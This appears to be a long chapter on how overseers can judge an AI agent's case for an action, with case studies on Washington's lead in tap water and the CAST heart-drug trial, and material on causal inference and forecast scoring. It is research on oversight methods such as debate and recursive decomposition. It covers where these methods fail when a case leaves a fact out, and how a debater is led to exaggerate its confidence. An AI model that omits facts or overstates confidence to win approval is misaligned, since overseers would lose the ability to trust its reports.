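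Some strains of streptococcus are resistant to penicillin, however. If Jones has one of those, there is a second argument:

1. Hardly anyone with a resistant strain recovers when treated with penicillin.
2. Jones has a resistant strain and has received penicillin.
3. So it is practically certain that Jones will not recover.

The premises of both arguments can be true together. Suppose 2 percent of streptococcal infections come from resistant strains, and only those patients fail to recover. The probability of recovery is then 0.98 for streptococcal infections in general and 0 for resistant ones. Both arguments also have the same form, because each applies a high probability for a group to one of its members. Hempel points out that deductive arguments cannot conflict in this way, because true premises never imply contradictory conclusions. The first argument contains no false step, so a critic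 has to add a laboratory result to refute it.

The usual remedy is the *requirement of total evidence*, which Hempel takes from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. It requires anyone who draws a probable conclusion to use all the available evidence that would change its probability. This rule concerns how arguments are used, not whether their form is correct, so a checker cannot tell from the steps alone whether someone has followed it.

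Sometimes a good theory shows that an omission is harmless. Hempel considers 10 milligrams of radon, which has a half-life of 3.82 days. After 7.64 days, between 2.4 and 2.6 milligrams will almost certainly remain. The prediction leaves out temperature, pressure and chemical surroundings, but physicists know that none of these affects the rate of decay. Doctors have no comparable theory of patients. Jones might also be over eighty with a weak heart, and the chance of recovery could be small in that group too.

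The requirement covers only evidence that someone has. If nobody has tested Jones's strain, a doctor who predicts recovery has used all the available evidence and is still wrong. Hempel distinguishes this from the case where science has already accepted the premises of both arguments. An overseer can require an agent to take account of accepted facts, but not of facts nobody has found.

### Further goals and unlisted conditions

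Arguments for actions can also fail when someone adds a goal, as the philosopher Anthony Kenny pointed out. A traveller who has to cross the river by noon may conclude that they should take the ten o'clock ferry. If they also want to bring their dog, and the ferry does not take dogs, the conclusion no longer holds. The ferry will still arrive before noon, so no factual claim in the original argument is false.

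A further fact can even turn a reason for an action into a reason against it. In an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy bases on Jonathan Dancy's work, the pleasure an action would give people is usually a reason to do it, but it counts against the action if those people enjoy the suffering of others. An overseer who has accepted "this will please many people" as a reason may have to reconsider after learning what those people enjoy.

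The artificial intelligence researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes met a related difficulty in the 1960s, when they tried to describe how actions change the world in a form that a program could use. Their *qualification problem* is that nobody can list all the conditions for an action to succeed. For someone to cross by ferry, the ferry has to be running and have room, but its engine also has to start, its crew has to turn up, and the landing on the other side has to be open. Some exceptions may be ones that nobody has imagined yet. In *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, Hempel (1962) likewise observes that a lighted cigarette sets a haystack on fire only under further conditions, which nobody can fully state.

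McCarthy and Hayes also described the *frame problem*, the problem of deciding what stays the same after an action. They needed to presume that things do not change without a known cause. McCarthy later proposed a more general rule, *circumscription*, under which a reasoner assumes that the only abnormalities in a situation are those the known facts require. Readers of a puzzle about crossing a river by canoe do this when they assume that there is no bridge. People could hardly plan without such presumptions, but presuming that there are no other abnormalities is not evidence that there are none.

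The fifth premise of the disinfectant case, that nothing else that matters will change, is a presumption of this sort. One thing the aqueduct's engineers needed to stay the same was the small amount of lead in the tap water. Keeping it small was a second goal, under a federal rule that predated the new limit on by-products.

### Lead in Washington's tap water

The aqueduct switched to chloramine on 1 November 2000. Many of Washington's *service lines*, the pipes that connect houses to the water mains, were made of lead. A utility exceeds the federal *action level* for lead, GAO explains, if more than a tenth of its tap samples contain over 15 parts per billion. Regulators therefore look at the 90th percentile, the level that nine-tenths of the samples do not exceed. EPA's final report of August 2007 gives these values, as the utility calculated them unless the table notes otherwise, for water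 that had stood in the pipes for some hours:

| Sampling period | 90th-percentile lead (parts per billion) |
|---|---|
| July–December 1998 | 7 |
| July–September 1999 | 12 |
| July 2000–June 2001 | 36 after EPA's correction, first reported as 8 |
| July 2001–June 2002 | 75 |
| January–June 2003 | 40 |
| July–December 2003 | 63 |
| January–June 2004 | 59 |
| July–December 2004 | 59 |

An engineering firm recalculated the figures for EPA and got somewhat lower values for the last three periods (61, 58 and 51), all still far above 15.

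The likely explanation begins in the mid-1990s, when the aqueduct added more chlorine to the water to control bacteria. The extra chlorine helped form a layer of lead dioxide, which hardly dissolves, inside the lead pipes. When chloramine replaced free chlorine, the water became less oxidising, so the layer changed into other lead compounds. These dissolve more easily, especially at low pH, and lead passed into the water.

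Two kinds of evidence support this account. Researchers used X-rays to analyse scale scraped from the inside of service lines from the city and found mostly lead dioxide, according to EPA's *Summary of Research Relevant to the D.C. Lead Issue*. The aqueduct also went back to free chlorine for about five weeks in April and May 2004, as it did every year. The utility took detailed samples at seven households, and EPA reported that lead levels during this period were up to ten times lower than at the same households under chloramine. EPA warned against drawing firm conclusions from so few homes, but the household samples agree well with the X-ray results.

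EPA attributes the rise to a combination of lead pipes, the strong chlorine used earlier, low and varying pH, and the switch to chloramine. From July 2000, EPA had also let the aqueduct and the utility operate with a lower minimum pH. But the pH had also varied before the switch, so EPA thinks it unlikely that these variations alone caused the rise.

The specific claims in the case for chloramine held up well. The highest quarterly average for trihalomethanes fell from 84 parts per billion in 1999 to 46 in 2006, according to EPA. Chloramine also protects well against bacteria, so the premise that it keeps the water safe in the pipes was sound in the sense intended, though it would have been false if "safe" was taken to include lead. But the case left out the fact that chlorine had been keeping lead out of the water.

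That fact also weakened some evidence that must have seemed reassuring. In samples taken from July 1994 to September 1999, the utility had met the action level, which suggested that Washington's pipes released little lead. But the pipes were carrying strongly chlorinated water at the time, so the samples were a poor guide to how much lead the same pipes would release under chloramine. Taking more samples in the late 1990s would not have fixed this.

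The omission had serious consequences. GAO writes that tests in the summer of 2003 found elevated lead in more than 4,000 homes. Samuels (2009) reports in *Lead and Children* that researchers linked the change of disinfectant to a sharp rise in blood lead levels among many of the city's children.

Even so, the aqueduct kept chloramine. EPA argued in 2004 that returning permanently to chlorine might lower the lead but would increase the risks from by-products. In August 2004, the aqueduct began adding orthophosphate, which protects pipes from corrosion, to the whole system. EPA (2015) reports that the utility has met the action level for lead since 2005 and that the latest 90th-percentile lead level was 4 parts per billion. The reasons for using chloramine were good, but with the missing fact added, they supported using it together with a corrosion inhibitor.

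### Dividing a case that leaves something out

Recursive decomposition would not have found the problem. A judge could have split the second premise into claims about each by-product, and split those into laboratory results that a chemist could confirm. Doing the same for the other specific premises would have produced a tree of true statements. None of them would have been about the lead in the pipes, because decomposition only divides what the agent has said, and the agent had not mentioned lead.

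The mistake in such a tree is in the rule for combining the answers. Judges approve the action if all the subclaims are true, but the action can still be bad. Li and colleagues assume that everybody agrees on this rule at the start. That is reasonable in arithmetic, since the number of primes up to 20 is always the number up to 10 plus the number from 11 to 20. For an action, agreeing on the rule means agreeing that nothing outside the list of subclaims matters.

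The agent can write this down as a premise, as in the disinfectant case, and the judge can then ask the agent to split it. Suppose the agent splits it by place and claims that nothing harmful will happen at the treatment plant, in the mains, in the service lines or in household plumbing. The harm in Washington arose in the service lines, so this split might have prompted somebody to ask what they were made of. But nobody can tell whether "nothing harmful will happen in the service lines" is true just by reading it. The agent might split that claim again into claims about bacteria, iron and copper, and omit lead a second time.

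A single number can also leave out data without showing it. The utility first reported a 90th percentile of 8 for the period that included the switch, because it had not counted all its samples. The engineering firm recalculated the figure from the same 50 samples and also got 8. The value became 36 only when EPA included the missing results in 2004.

### When the opponent can name the omission

A supporter of debate can reply that the opponent is free to point out what the agent left out, as well as attack what it said. In Irving and colleagues' holiday example, the objection about the passport doesn't contradict anything about Bali's attractions. It is a defeater, and the reply about expedited passports defeats it in turn. Similarly, in Pollock's theory of justified belief, a conclusion is warranted if an argument from all of one's evidence supports it and remains undefeated after every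 objection and reply.

The reply is good when the opponent knows the missing fact. If a laboratory report on Jones's infection exists, the opponent can cite it and the judge can read it. Debate can also catch an agent that deliberately omits something, provided the opponent has the same information and an incentive to reveal it.

If neither debater knows the overturning fact, neither can raise it. If the debaters are two copies of one model, as in Barnes's example of a debate about a plan, the opponent starts with the same gaps in knowledge as the agent. The opponent of an action also cannot rerun the world the way debater B reruns the program in the transcript protocol, so the opponent's failure to object is much weaker evidence than debater B's that nothing is missing.

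It is hard to say how much an opponent could have known in November 2000. The 90th percentile lead level had been 18 parts per billion in the first half of 1992, before the aqueduct raised the chlorine, so a careful reader of the records had some reason to ask about lead. EPA cites 2001 work on how poorly lead dioxide dissolves, which suggests that a few specialists knew some of the relevant chemistry at about that time. However, the standard theory behind the federal lead rule was based on a different kind of scale in the pipes, and it led people to focus on pH and alkalinity. EPA also notes that not every system with lead in its plumbing should expect to exceed the action level after such a switch, so an opponent who mentioned only the lead pipes might well have lost the debate.

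The connection was not obvious even after the lead appeared. The city's water utility named chloramine as the possible cause on 20 May 2004, about three and a half years after the switch (WASA, 2004). DC Water's *EPA Lead and Copper Monitoring Results* now describes the change in treatment as the likely cause.

An opponent who knows of no particular omission can still object that the agent has probably overlooked something. That objection is true of almost every proposal, including one to keep using chlorine, so it does not help the judge tell good cases from bad ones. The flaw in an obfuscated argument is somewhere in its text, but no amount of computation on the disinfectant proposal's text would have revealed what was inside Washington's pipes.

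People found that out by examining the pipes. In March 2004 the utility began running treated water through service lines that workers had dug up, and EPA reports that the lead in these test loops came close to the highest levels in people's homes. EPA has since recommended that utilities study corrosion control before they introduce chloramine. A similar trial in 2000 might have shown the rise in lead before the water reached any house, even if nobody understood the chemistry of the scale, but only if someone had thought to measure lead.

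## Premises about causes

EPA's estimate of how much chloramine reduced the by-products in Washington's water is a claim about a cause. Chemists could measure the by-products after the aqueduct switched from chlorine to chloramine, but nobody could measure what the same water would have contained without the switch. Anyone who credits chloramine with the whole drop assumes that the level would otherwise have stayed about the same.

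A case for an action needs at least one *causal premise*, which compares what will happen if someone takes the action with what would happen otherwise. "The patient took the drug and recovered" gives only half of that comparison, since the patient might have recovered anyway.

### Two outcomes and one observation

Statisticians write the comparison in terms of *potential outcomes*. For a unit *u*, such as a patient, a pipe or a city, *Y*₁(*u*) is the outcome with the action and *Y*₀(*u*) is the outcome without it. The causal effect of the action on the unit is *Y*₁(*u*) − *Y*₀(*u*).

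Van Buuren, in *Problem of causal inference*, gives the example of Joyce, a patient who would live another four years with the standard treatment but only one with a new kind of surgery. The surgery would shorten her life by three years. But if she has the standard treatment, her doctors will never learn how long she would have lived with the surgery. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, calls this the *fundamental problem of causal inference*. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same unit, so nobody can observe the treatment's effect on that unit.

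People get around the problem in two ways. One is to assume that two units, or one unit at two different times, would respond alike. Someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on concludes that the switch caused it, because they assume the room would otherwise have stayed dark. Holland points out that they would be less sure if the light had already been going on and off for no apparent reason.

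The other way is to give up on the individual effect and estimate the average effect, E(*Y*₁) − E(*Y*₀), where E means the average over a population. Data from patients who take a drug help estimate the first term, and data from patients who don't take it help estimate the second. But the average may be a poor guide to the effect on any particular unit. If a drug adds three years to half the patients' lives and takes three years from the rest, its average effect is zero. An overseer often has to rule on a single unit, such as Washington's only water system.

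### Two models of the same records

A *causal model* describes which quantities affect which, and people use it to predict what an intervention will do. The same observations can fit several models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of children who play violent video games and are aggressive in the playground. The games may cause the aggression, aggressive children may seek out the games, or something else, such as bullying, may cause both.

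More detailed records do not always help. Suppose an AI agent that runs part of a chemical plant proposes adding a stabiliser to every batch. The records of 800 earlier batches, with numbers invented for the example, show how many spoiled:

| | With stabiliser | Without stabiliser |
|---|---|---|
| Hot batches | 150 of 300 (50%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Cool batches | 10 of 100 (10%) | 60 of 300 (20%) |
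| All batches | 160 of 400 (40%) | 120 of 400 (30%) |

In the first model, some batches run hot for reasons unrelated to the stabiliser, and the operators add it mostly to those. A fair comparison therefore compares treated and untreated batches separately among the hot and the cool. In both groups, the stabiliser lowers the spoilage rate by 10 percentage points. Since half of all batches run hot, 30 percent would spoil if every batch received the stabiliser, compared with 40 percent if none did.

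In the second model, the operators add the stabiliser without regard to temperature, but it gives off heat, which raises the chance of a hot batch from a quarter to three quarters. Comparing hot batches only with other hot batches would now hide the harm, so the bottom row is the right one. If every batch got the stabiliser, 40 percent would spoil, compared with 30 percent if none did.

Both models reproduce every number in the table. The overseer should approve the proposal if the first model is true and reject it if the second is. A critic cannot point to a wrong entry, because the table has none, and another million batches in the same proportions would not help the overseer tell which model is true.

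A log showing that the batches were hot before the operators added anything would count against the second model, but that would be a new fact about the plant. Even then, a third model might be true, in which an unrecorded impurity both led the operators to use the stabiliser and spoiled the batches. In that case, no row of the table gives the stabiliser's effect.

### Assumptions that identify an effect

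An effect is *identifiable* if someone who knows the causal model could calculate it from the distribution of the observed quantities alone. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) uses this standard definition in a test of AI models. More data make the estimate of an identifiable effect more precise but do not make an unidentifiable effect identifiable.

Holland calls the raw difference between the two groups the *prima facie* effect. In the table, it is a 10-point increase in spoilage, but if the first model is true, the real effect is a 10-point reduction. The batches that got the stabiliser were mostly hot, and 50 percent of them would have spoiled without it, compared with 30 percent of the other batches. This 20-point disadvantage makes a helpful stabiliser look harmful. Nobody observed the 50 percent figure, because all of those batches were treated.

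The prima facie effect equals the average effect if the choice of who gets the action is statistically independent of both potential outcomes. Assigning units at random makes this *independence assumption* plausible. Without random assignment, analysts usually rely on the weaker assumption that the choice is independent of the potential outcomes among units that share certain recorded characteristics. The *back-door criterion* is a rule for using a causal model to choose those characteristics. Roughly, they must account for every route by which a common cause links the action to the outcome, and none of them can be an effect of the action. Temperature meets the criterion in the first model of the plant but not in the second.

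| Assumption | Can data test it? |
|---|---|
| One unit's outcome does not depend on which other units get the action | Partly, by varying how many units get it |
| The choice is independent of the potential outcomes, at least among similar units | No, because it concerns outcomes that nobody observed |
| Every kind of unit sometimes gets the action and sometimes does not | Yes, by counting |
| The effect is the same for every unit | Partly, since different averages in different groups would refute it |

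The notation already relies on the first assumption, because it gives each unit one outcome with the action and one without. A traveller who takes the ferry may arrive by noon, but the ferry fills up if an agent gives every traveller the same advice. The last assumption is needed only to apply an average effect to a particular unit.

A critic in a debate can point to the independence assumption as precisely as to a wrong column in a sum. The agent can then defend the assumption using what it knows about how the operators chose, and the judge has to decide how much to trust that account.

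### Drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. Doctors who wanted to prevent sudden deaths reasoned as follows:

1. Patients with frequent extra beats are more likely to die.
2. Certain drugs suppress the extra beats.
3. So the drugs will prevent deaths.

The first premise was well established, and *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) begins with it. Doctors prescribed the drugs widely without verified evidence that they reduced sudden death, according to the Japanese *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias*.

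The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested the conclusion. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, an entry in a trial database, reports that 27 clinical centres began assigning patients in June 1987. The patients had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. They first took the drugs openly so that the investigators could identify those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed. Only these patients entered the main comparison, which randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo without telling them or their doctors which. The second premise was therefore true of these patients before the comparison started.

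In April 1989 the investigators stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. After an average of ten months, the deaths were:

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

About 8.3 percent of the patients on the drugs died, compared with 3.5 percent of those on placebo, or roughly one extra death for every 21 patients treated. NEJM Journal Watch, which summarises medical research for doctors, describes the difference as highly significant.

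Doctors could hardly have noticed this in their own practice. Fainting, heart failure, new heart attacks and other non-fatal events were about equally common in both groups. A doctor who prescribed the drugs would have seen the extra beats disappear without any increase in these warning signs, and would have had no placebo group to compare the deaths against.

Good evidence supported both stated premises, but the argument also needed an unstated causal premise, that suppressing the extra beats with these drugs would lower the risk of death. The link between extra beats and deaths did not show this, because damaged heart muscle might have caused both. If so, suppressing the beats would not have removed the danger. The extra beats were a *surrogate*, a measurement used in place of the outcome people care about, and an action can improve a surrogate while making the outcome worse.

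### Which premise was false

The trial showed that the conclusion was false, but not what was wrong with the reasoning. At least three explanations fit the deaths. The extra beats may only have been a sign of damage, and the drugs may have done harm in some other way. Or the beats may have caused some deaths, and the drugs may have prevented those but caused a larger number of others. Or suppressing the beats may itself have been harmful. The investigators reported that the mechanism behind the additional deaths was unknown.

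In the early twentieth century, the physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem observed in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that a physicist must combine a hypothesis with many other theories, including theories about the instruments, to derive a prediction. If the prediction fails, the physicist learns that the hypothesis or at least one of the other theories is false, but not which.

One of Duhem's examples is Newton's theory that light consists of tiny projectiles. The theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and Foucault's experiment found the opposite. Duhem argues that this result refuted Newton's whole set of assumptions, including those about how water acts on the projectiles. He thought physicists who cared enough to try could have built a different projectile theory that agreed with the experiment.

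Duhem contrasts this with proof by contradiction in mathematics. A mathematician who derives an absurdity from one assumption and several theorems can blame the assumption, because the theorems are proven. A physicist's other premises could also be wrong. Duhem compares the physicist to a doctor, who has to infer the illness from symptoms of the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take the watch apart and examine each wheel.

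Duhem thought the problem was serious only in physics and that the logic of experiments in physiology was simple. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, later philosophers have mostly held that the problem arises in every science. The results of CAST support their view.

A critic could find the mistake in the sum of odd numbers with eight additions. To find the mistake in the argument for the heart drugs, a critic would have to test each suspect premise with an experiment that itself rests on further premises. Critics may therefore be unable to find the flaw in an argument even after everybody knows that its conclusion was false.

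Past successes are an unreliable guide to which premise is wrong when a prediction fails. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers blamed the assumption that there were only seven planets, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury's orbit also differed from the theory's predictions, astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the sun. Vulcan did not exist. The error was in Newton's theory, which Einstein's later replaced.

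In *Demystifying Underdetermination*, the philosopher Larry Laudan objects that such arguments confuse what is logically possible with what is reasonable. He denies that people are entitled to keep a hypothesis merely because they could somehow reconcile it with the evidence. This is a good reply to someone who would blame anything at all to save a hypothesis. For example, nobody had reason to suspect that the CAST investigators had miscounted the dead. But Laudan's objection helps little with the three explanations of the deaths, since all of them were reasonable.

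An overseer may also reply that further experiments can isolate the false premise. The CAST investigators continued with a third drug, moricizine, and *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that they changed the protocol to enrol patients more likely to have serious arrhythmias. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who took a placebo or nothing. In the long-term phase, arrhythmias caused death or cardiac arrest in 49 patients on moricizine and 42 on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

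The second trial made it unlikely that the problem was limited to encainide and flecainide. It did not show whether extra beats cause deaths, because the investigators had no way to remove the beats without changing anything else in the heart. The trial led to about fourteen additional deaths or cardiac arrests in two weeks, and it continued into 1991.

An overseer ruling only on encainide and flecainide doesn't need to know which premise was false, because the randomized trial tested the whole chain of reasoning at once and the drugs failed. Knowing which one was false becomes important when somebody proposes another drug or another group of patients.

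### Causes that act together

*Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, a later medical review, attributes the additional deaths to scars in the heart muscle and to areas of muscle that still lacked blood. If that is right, the drugs were dangerous in combination with the damage. Two causes *interact* when the effect of one depends on the other.

Suppose a plant produces 60 units an hour with two valves closed, 61 with only one open, and 90 with both open. An overseer who asks about the valves one at a time will correctly learn that opening either one alone hardly helps, but would be wrong to conclude that opening both hardly helps. No rule for combining subclaims could derive 90 from the two separate results.

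The same pattern can hide harm, as when chloramine released lead from pipes that years of strong chlorine had coated. Testing every combination soon becomes impossible as the number of controls grows. A system with 25 controls has 300 pairs of controls, and more than 33 million possible settings even if each control can only be on or off. An investigator therefore needs some understanding of the mechanism to decide which combinations to try.

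### New places and changed behaviour

A causal premise often comes from a study of people or places other than those the action would affect, as when Fairfax County's experience supported a change in Washington. Applying an effect found in one population to another is called *transport*, and it can fail even if the study was perfect.

Suppose a drug raises the death rate by 6 percentage points among patients with scarred hearts and lowers it by 2 points among everyone else. In a trial where 80 percent of the patients have scars, the average effect is 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 2, a rise of 4.4 points. In a population where 10 percent have scars, it is 0.1 × 6 − 0.9 × 2, a fall of 1.2 points. The overseer can reweight the results this way only if the effect within each group is the same in both populations and the populations don't differ in any other relevant way. The second condition is another claim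 that a list is complete, in this case the list of relevant differences.

Doctors still disagree about how far the CAST result applies. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly applied a finding about patients with recent heart attacks to people with different heart conditions. The CAST patients also received little of the treatment now used to restore blood flow. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide* reports that only 19 percent had had an artery widened with a balloon and another 19 percent had had bypass surgery.

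Some evidence suggests that the drug is less dangerous in other patients. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs* describes a comparison of 236 people who took flecainide for rhythm disorders that start above the ventricles with 154 patients from a clinic at Duke University. Survival over six years did not differ significantly, but the comparison was not randomized, and one with groups of this size could miss a moderate difference. An overseer who rejects a proposal because something similar failed elsewhere is also making a transport assumption.

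A further difficulty is that people react to policies. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another, since people base their decisions on what they expect the government to do. This is known as the *Lucas critique*.

The usual example is unemployment and inflation. In a simple model with invented numbers, unemployment is 5 percent minus half the amount by which inflation exceeds what people expected. If people expect inflation of 2 percent and it turns out to be 6, unemployment falls to 3 percent. A government that sees such episodes may decide to keep inflation at 6 percent. Once people expect 6 percent and build it into wages and prices, unemployment returns to 5 percent. The government's records were accurate, but its policy changed the expectations that the relationship depended on.

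An AI agent's policy can have the same effect. Suppose an agent at an online shop finds that most fraudulent orders come from new accounts and proposes to block large orders from them. Fraudsters may respond by buying old accounts. A small trial might not reveal this, because few fraudsters would bother to adapt to a rule that affected one customer in a hundred.

### Causal reasoning by language models

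Recent language models are good at reading a causal model from a description and worse at recognising what it leaves undetermined. Leban and colleagues gave twelve AI models stories based on a hidden causal model, along with data, and asked them to estimate effects or abstain if the effect was not identifiable. Every AI model recovered the causal structure almost perfectly from the stories. The most common reasoning error was claiming that an effect was identifiable when it wasn't.

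In one example, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, irrigation increases soil erosion, and a hidden property of the soil affects both irrigation and erosion. The subsidy influences erosion only through irrigation, but that is not enough to calculate irrigation's average effect on erosion. Farmers who respond to the subsidy may differ from those who don't, so the calculation needs a further assumption, such as an equal effect on every farm.

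OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best at such judgements, passing 96 percent of the yes-or-no and abstention tasks on the more realistic of two exams. Some other models answered nearly every identifiable question correctly but abstained on only about half of the unidentifiable ones. An overseer therefore can't assume that a model that makes competent estimates will abstain when no estimate is justified. *Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also finds that language models are brittle on *counterfactual* questions, which ask what would have happened if something had been different.

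Choosing which experiments to run is even harder for models. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) put AI agents in charge of simulated production systems whose output had dropped. Each system had about 25 controls, and the agent had 15 experiments to find a repair. To pass, the agent had to explain the cause correctly and find a repair that achieved at least 90 percent of the improvement from the best known repair. GPT-6 Astra passed in 43 percent of the systems, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32 percent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 17 percent.

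Some systems contained a trap like the one in CAST, a control that improved the reported output but not the true objective. The three leading models repaired between 72 and 78 percent of these systems. When two controls worked mainly in combination, GPT-6 Astra found a working repair in 61 percent of systems and Claude Opus 5.5 in 3 percent. No model repaired more than 6 percent of the systems with two independent causes. The figures for the GPT models come from only six systems of each kind, with three attempts at each.

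The systems were artificial, and Chen and colleagues assigned the causal roles at random so that knowledge of agriculture or medicine would not help. Real investigators can use such knowledge to narrow the search. In the artificial systems, a simple script that ranked the controls by their correlation with the output and then tested them repaired 51 percent of the systems, while the best AI agent repaired 53 percent.

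Agents that had tried a working repair nearly always recommended it, but only 55 percent of the working repairs came with a correct causal explanation. An overseer who rejected every proposal with a faulty explanation would have turned down almost half of the repairs that worked.

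## Premises about the future

In the simulated systems of Chen and colleagues, an agent could run an experiment to check that a repair worked before recommending it. Outside a simulation, an overseer usually has to approve or reject an action before seeing its results. The case for an action therefore relies on at least one *forecast*, a claim about what will happen after the decision, which the overseer has to judge without knowing the outcome.

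### Why a forecast stays open

*Resolution* is the event that shows whether a forecast came true. Suppose the agent that proposed chloramine in 2000 had added, "There is a 95 percent chance that lead in the tap water stays below the action level next year." The utility's sampling results would have been the resolution, and nobody could have learned them earlier by splitting the claim into parts or thinking harder about it.

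Even the judgment of whether a forecast came true can be wrong. The utility's first figure for the year of the switch was below the action level, so the forecast would have counted as true until EPA corrected the figure in 2004. Careful forecasters write down in advance which measurement will decide the question, who will take it and by when.

One outcome also cannot refute a probability. Events with a 5 percent chance do happen, so an agent that gave a 95 percent chance that the lead would not rise could have been right about the probability even though it rose. The outcome is still evidence about whose estimate was better. If a rival had given the rise a 50 percent chance, ten times the agent's 5 percent, the odds that the rival had the better estimate would go up tenfold.

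Nobody can check a forecast about what a rejected option would have done. If the overseer had turned down chloramine, nobody would have learned its effect on Washington's pipes. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that prediction markets, where people bet on future events, have to refund bets on "what happens if X" when X does not occur. An overseer cannot avoid this problem, and the agent's record will contain only the actions the overseer approved.

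Selective approval can make an agent look more reliable than it is. Suppose an agent makes 100 proposals and claims a 95 percent chance of success for each. Eighty are routine and really have that chance, while 20 are risky and have a 50 percent chance. If the overseer approves only the routine ones, about 76 of the 80 will succeed, which matches the agent's claim. The first risky proposal the overseer approves will still have only a 50 percent chance of success, despite the agent's excellent record.

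### Calibration and scoring rules

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events happen as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply. For example, about 70 percent of the events given a 70 percent chance should happen.

Forecasts can be calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, someone who says "30 percent" every morning is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. A better forecaster, who says 60 percent on half the days and 0 percent on the other half, can also be calibrated.

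A *scoring rule* assigns a number to each forecast based on its outcome, and can reward forecasts for being both calibrated and informative. The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the average of (*q* − *y*)², where *q* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent gets 0.25. In the example, the first forecaster can expect a score of 0.21 and the second 0.12.

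A scoring rule is *proper* if reporting one's real belief gives the best expected score. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability *p* but reports *q*, the expected Brier score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The second term does not depend on the report, and the first is smallest when *q* = *p*, so forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe. This would not hold if the penalty were the plain distance between *q* and *y* instead of its square. The expected penalty would then be *p* + *q*(1 − 2*p*), and a forecaster who believed 70 percent would do best by reporting 100 percent.

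The *logarithmic score* is also proper. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, measured in nats. The best score is 0, and the score falls without limit as that probability approaches zero.

### An overconfident debater

Barnes and Christiano needed a scoring rule because their debaters had to state probabilities. If the right probability of a claim is 98 percent and a dishonest debater says 99.99, the claim will turn out true 98 percent of the time, and each time the dishonest debater will look better. Training debaters to win as often as possible would therefore teach them to exaggerate. Under the logarithmic score, the two debaters get:

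| Stated probability | Score if true (98% of the time) | Score if false (2% of the time) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | −0.0202 | −3.912 | −0.098 |
| 99.99% | −0.0001 | −9.210 | −0.184 |

The dishonest debater loses by about 0.086 nats on average. The advantage is only 0.02 nats when the claim is true, but the extra loss is 5.3 nats when it is false, so one false claim cancels the gains from about 264 true ones.

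*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of eleven analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports that 38 percent of the winners in an autumn 2025 tournament stopped their forecasting bots from giving extreme probabilities. According to the synthesis, the likely reason is that one confident mistake can erase a season's gains.

The penalty for exaggeration depends on the scoring rule. Under the Brier score, the dishonest debater loses by only (0.9999 − 0.98)², about 0.0004. An overseer who cares about the difference between a 2 percent chance of disaster and a 0.01 percent chance should prefer the logarithmic score, which penalizes that difference much more heavily.

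Barnes and Christiano proposed training debaters to maximise their expected score instead of their number of wins. This removes the reason to exaggerate, but someone still has to supply the outcomes needed for scoring. A computer can check a claim about arithmetic during the debate, but a claim about next year's water can't be scored until after the judge has ruled.

### How long a record has to be

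Suppose an agent says before each of many actions that it has a 98 percent chance of causing no harm. The overseer suspects that the real figure is 96 percent, which would mean twice as much harm. A common standard for such a test is a 5 percent chance of wrongly accusing an accurate agent and an 80 percent chance of catching one whose real figure is 96. The usual approximation for the number of resolved forecasts is

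*n* ≈ [(1.645 × √(0.98 × 0.02) + 0.842 × √(0.96 × 0.04)) / 0.02]² ≈ 390.

The square roots measure how much individual outcomes scatter under each hypothesis, and 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the two error rates. In 390 actions, the overseer would expect about 8 harms from an accurate agent and 16 from the other. With so few harms, the approximation gives a slightly low number of actions, and an exact calculation gives 424. An overseer who initially suspects that the agent deserves 96%, and wants evidence that it deserves 98%, needs about 485 actions.

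Gross overconfidence can be detected much sooner. If an agent claims that each action has a 99.99 percent chance of success and the real chance is 98 percent, there is an 87 percent chance of at least one failure in the first hundred actions, compared with 1 percent if the claim is correct.

Rarer harms soon require an impractical number of forecasts. Distinguishing a harm rate of 0.1 percent from 0.2 percent takes about 8,000 resolved forecasts, and distinguishing 0.01 percent from 0.02 percent takes about 80,000. Even after 390 actions without any harm, the rate could still be almost 0.8 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Showing that it was below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 harmless actions.

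All these figures depend on the outcomes being independent. If one change of disinfectant raises lead levels in every district of a city, a hundred forecasts about a hundred districts will all be wrong for the same reason, and the overseer will learn about as much from them as from one forecast.

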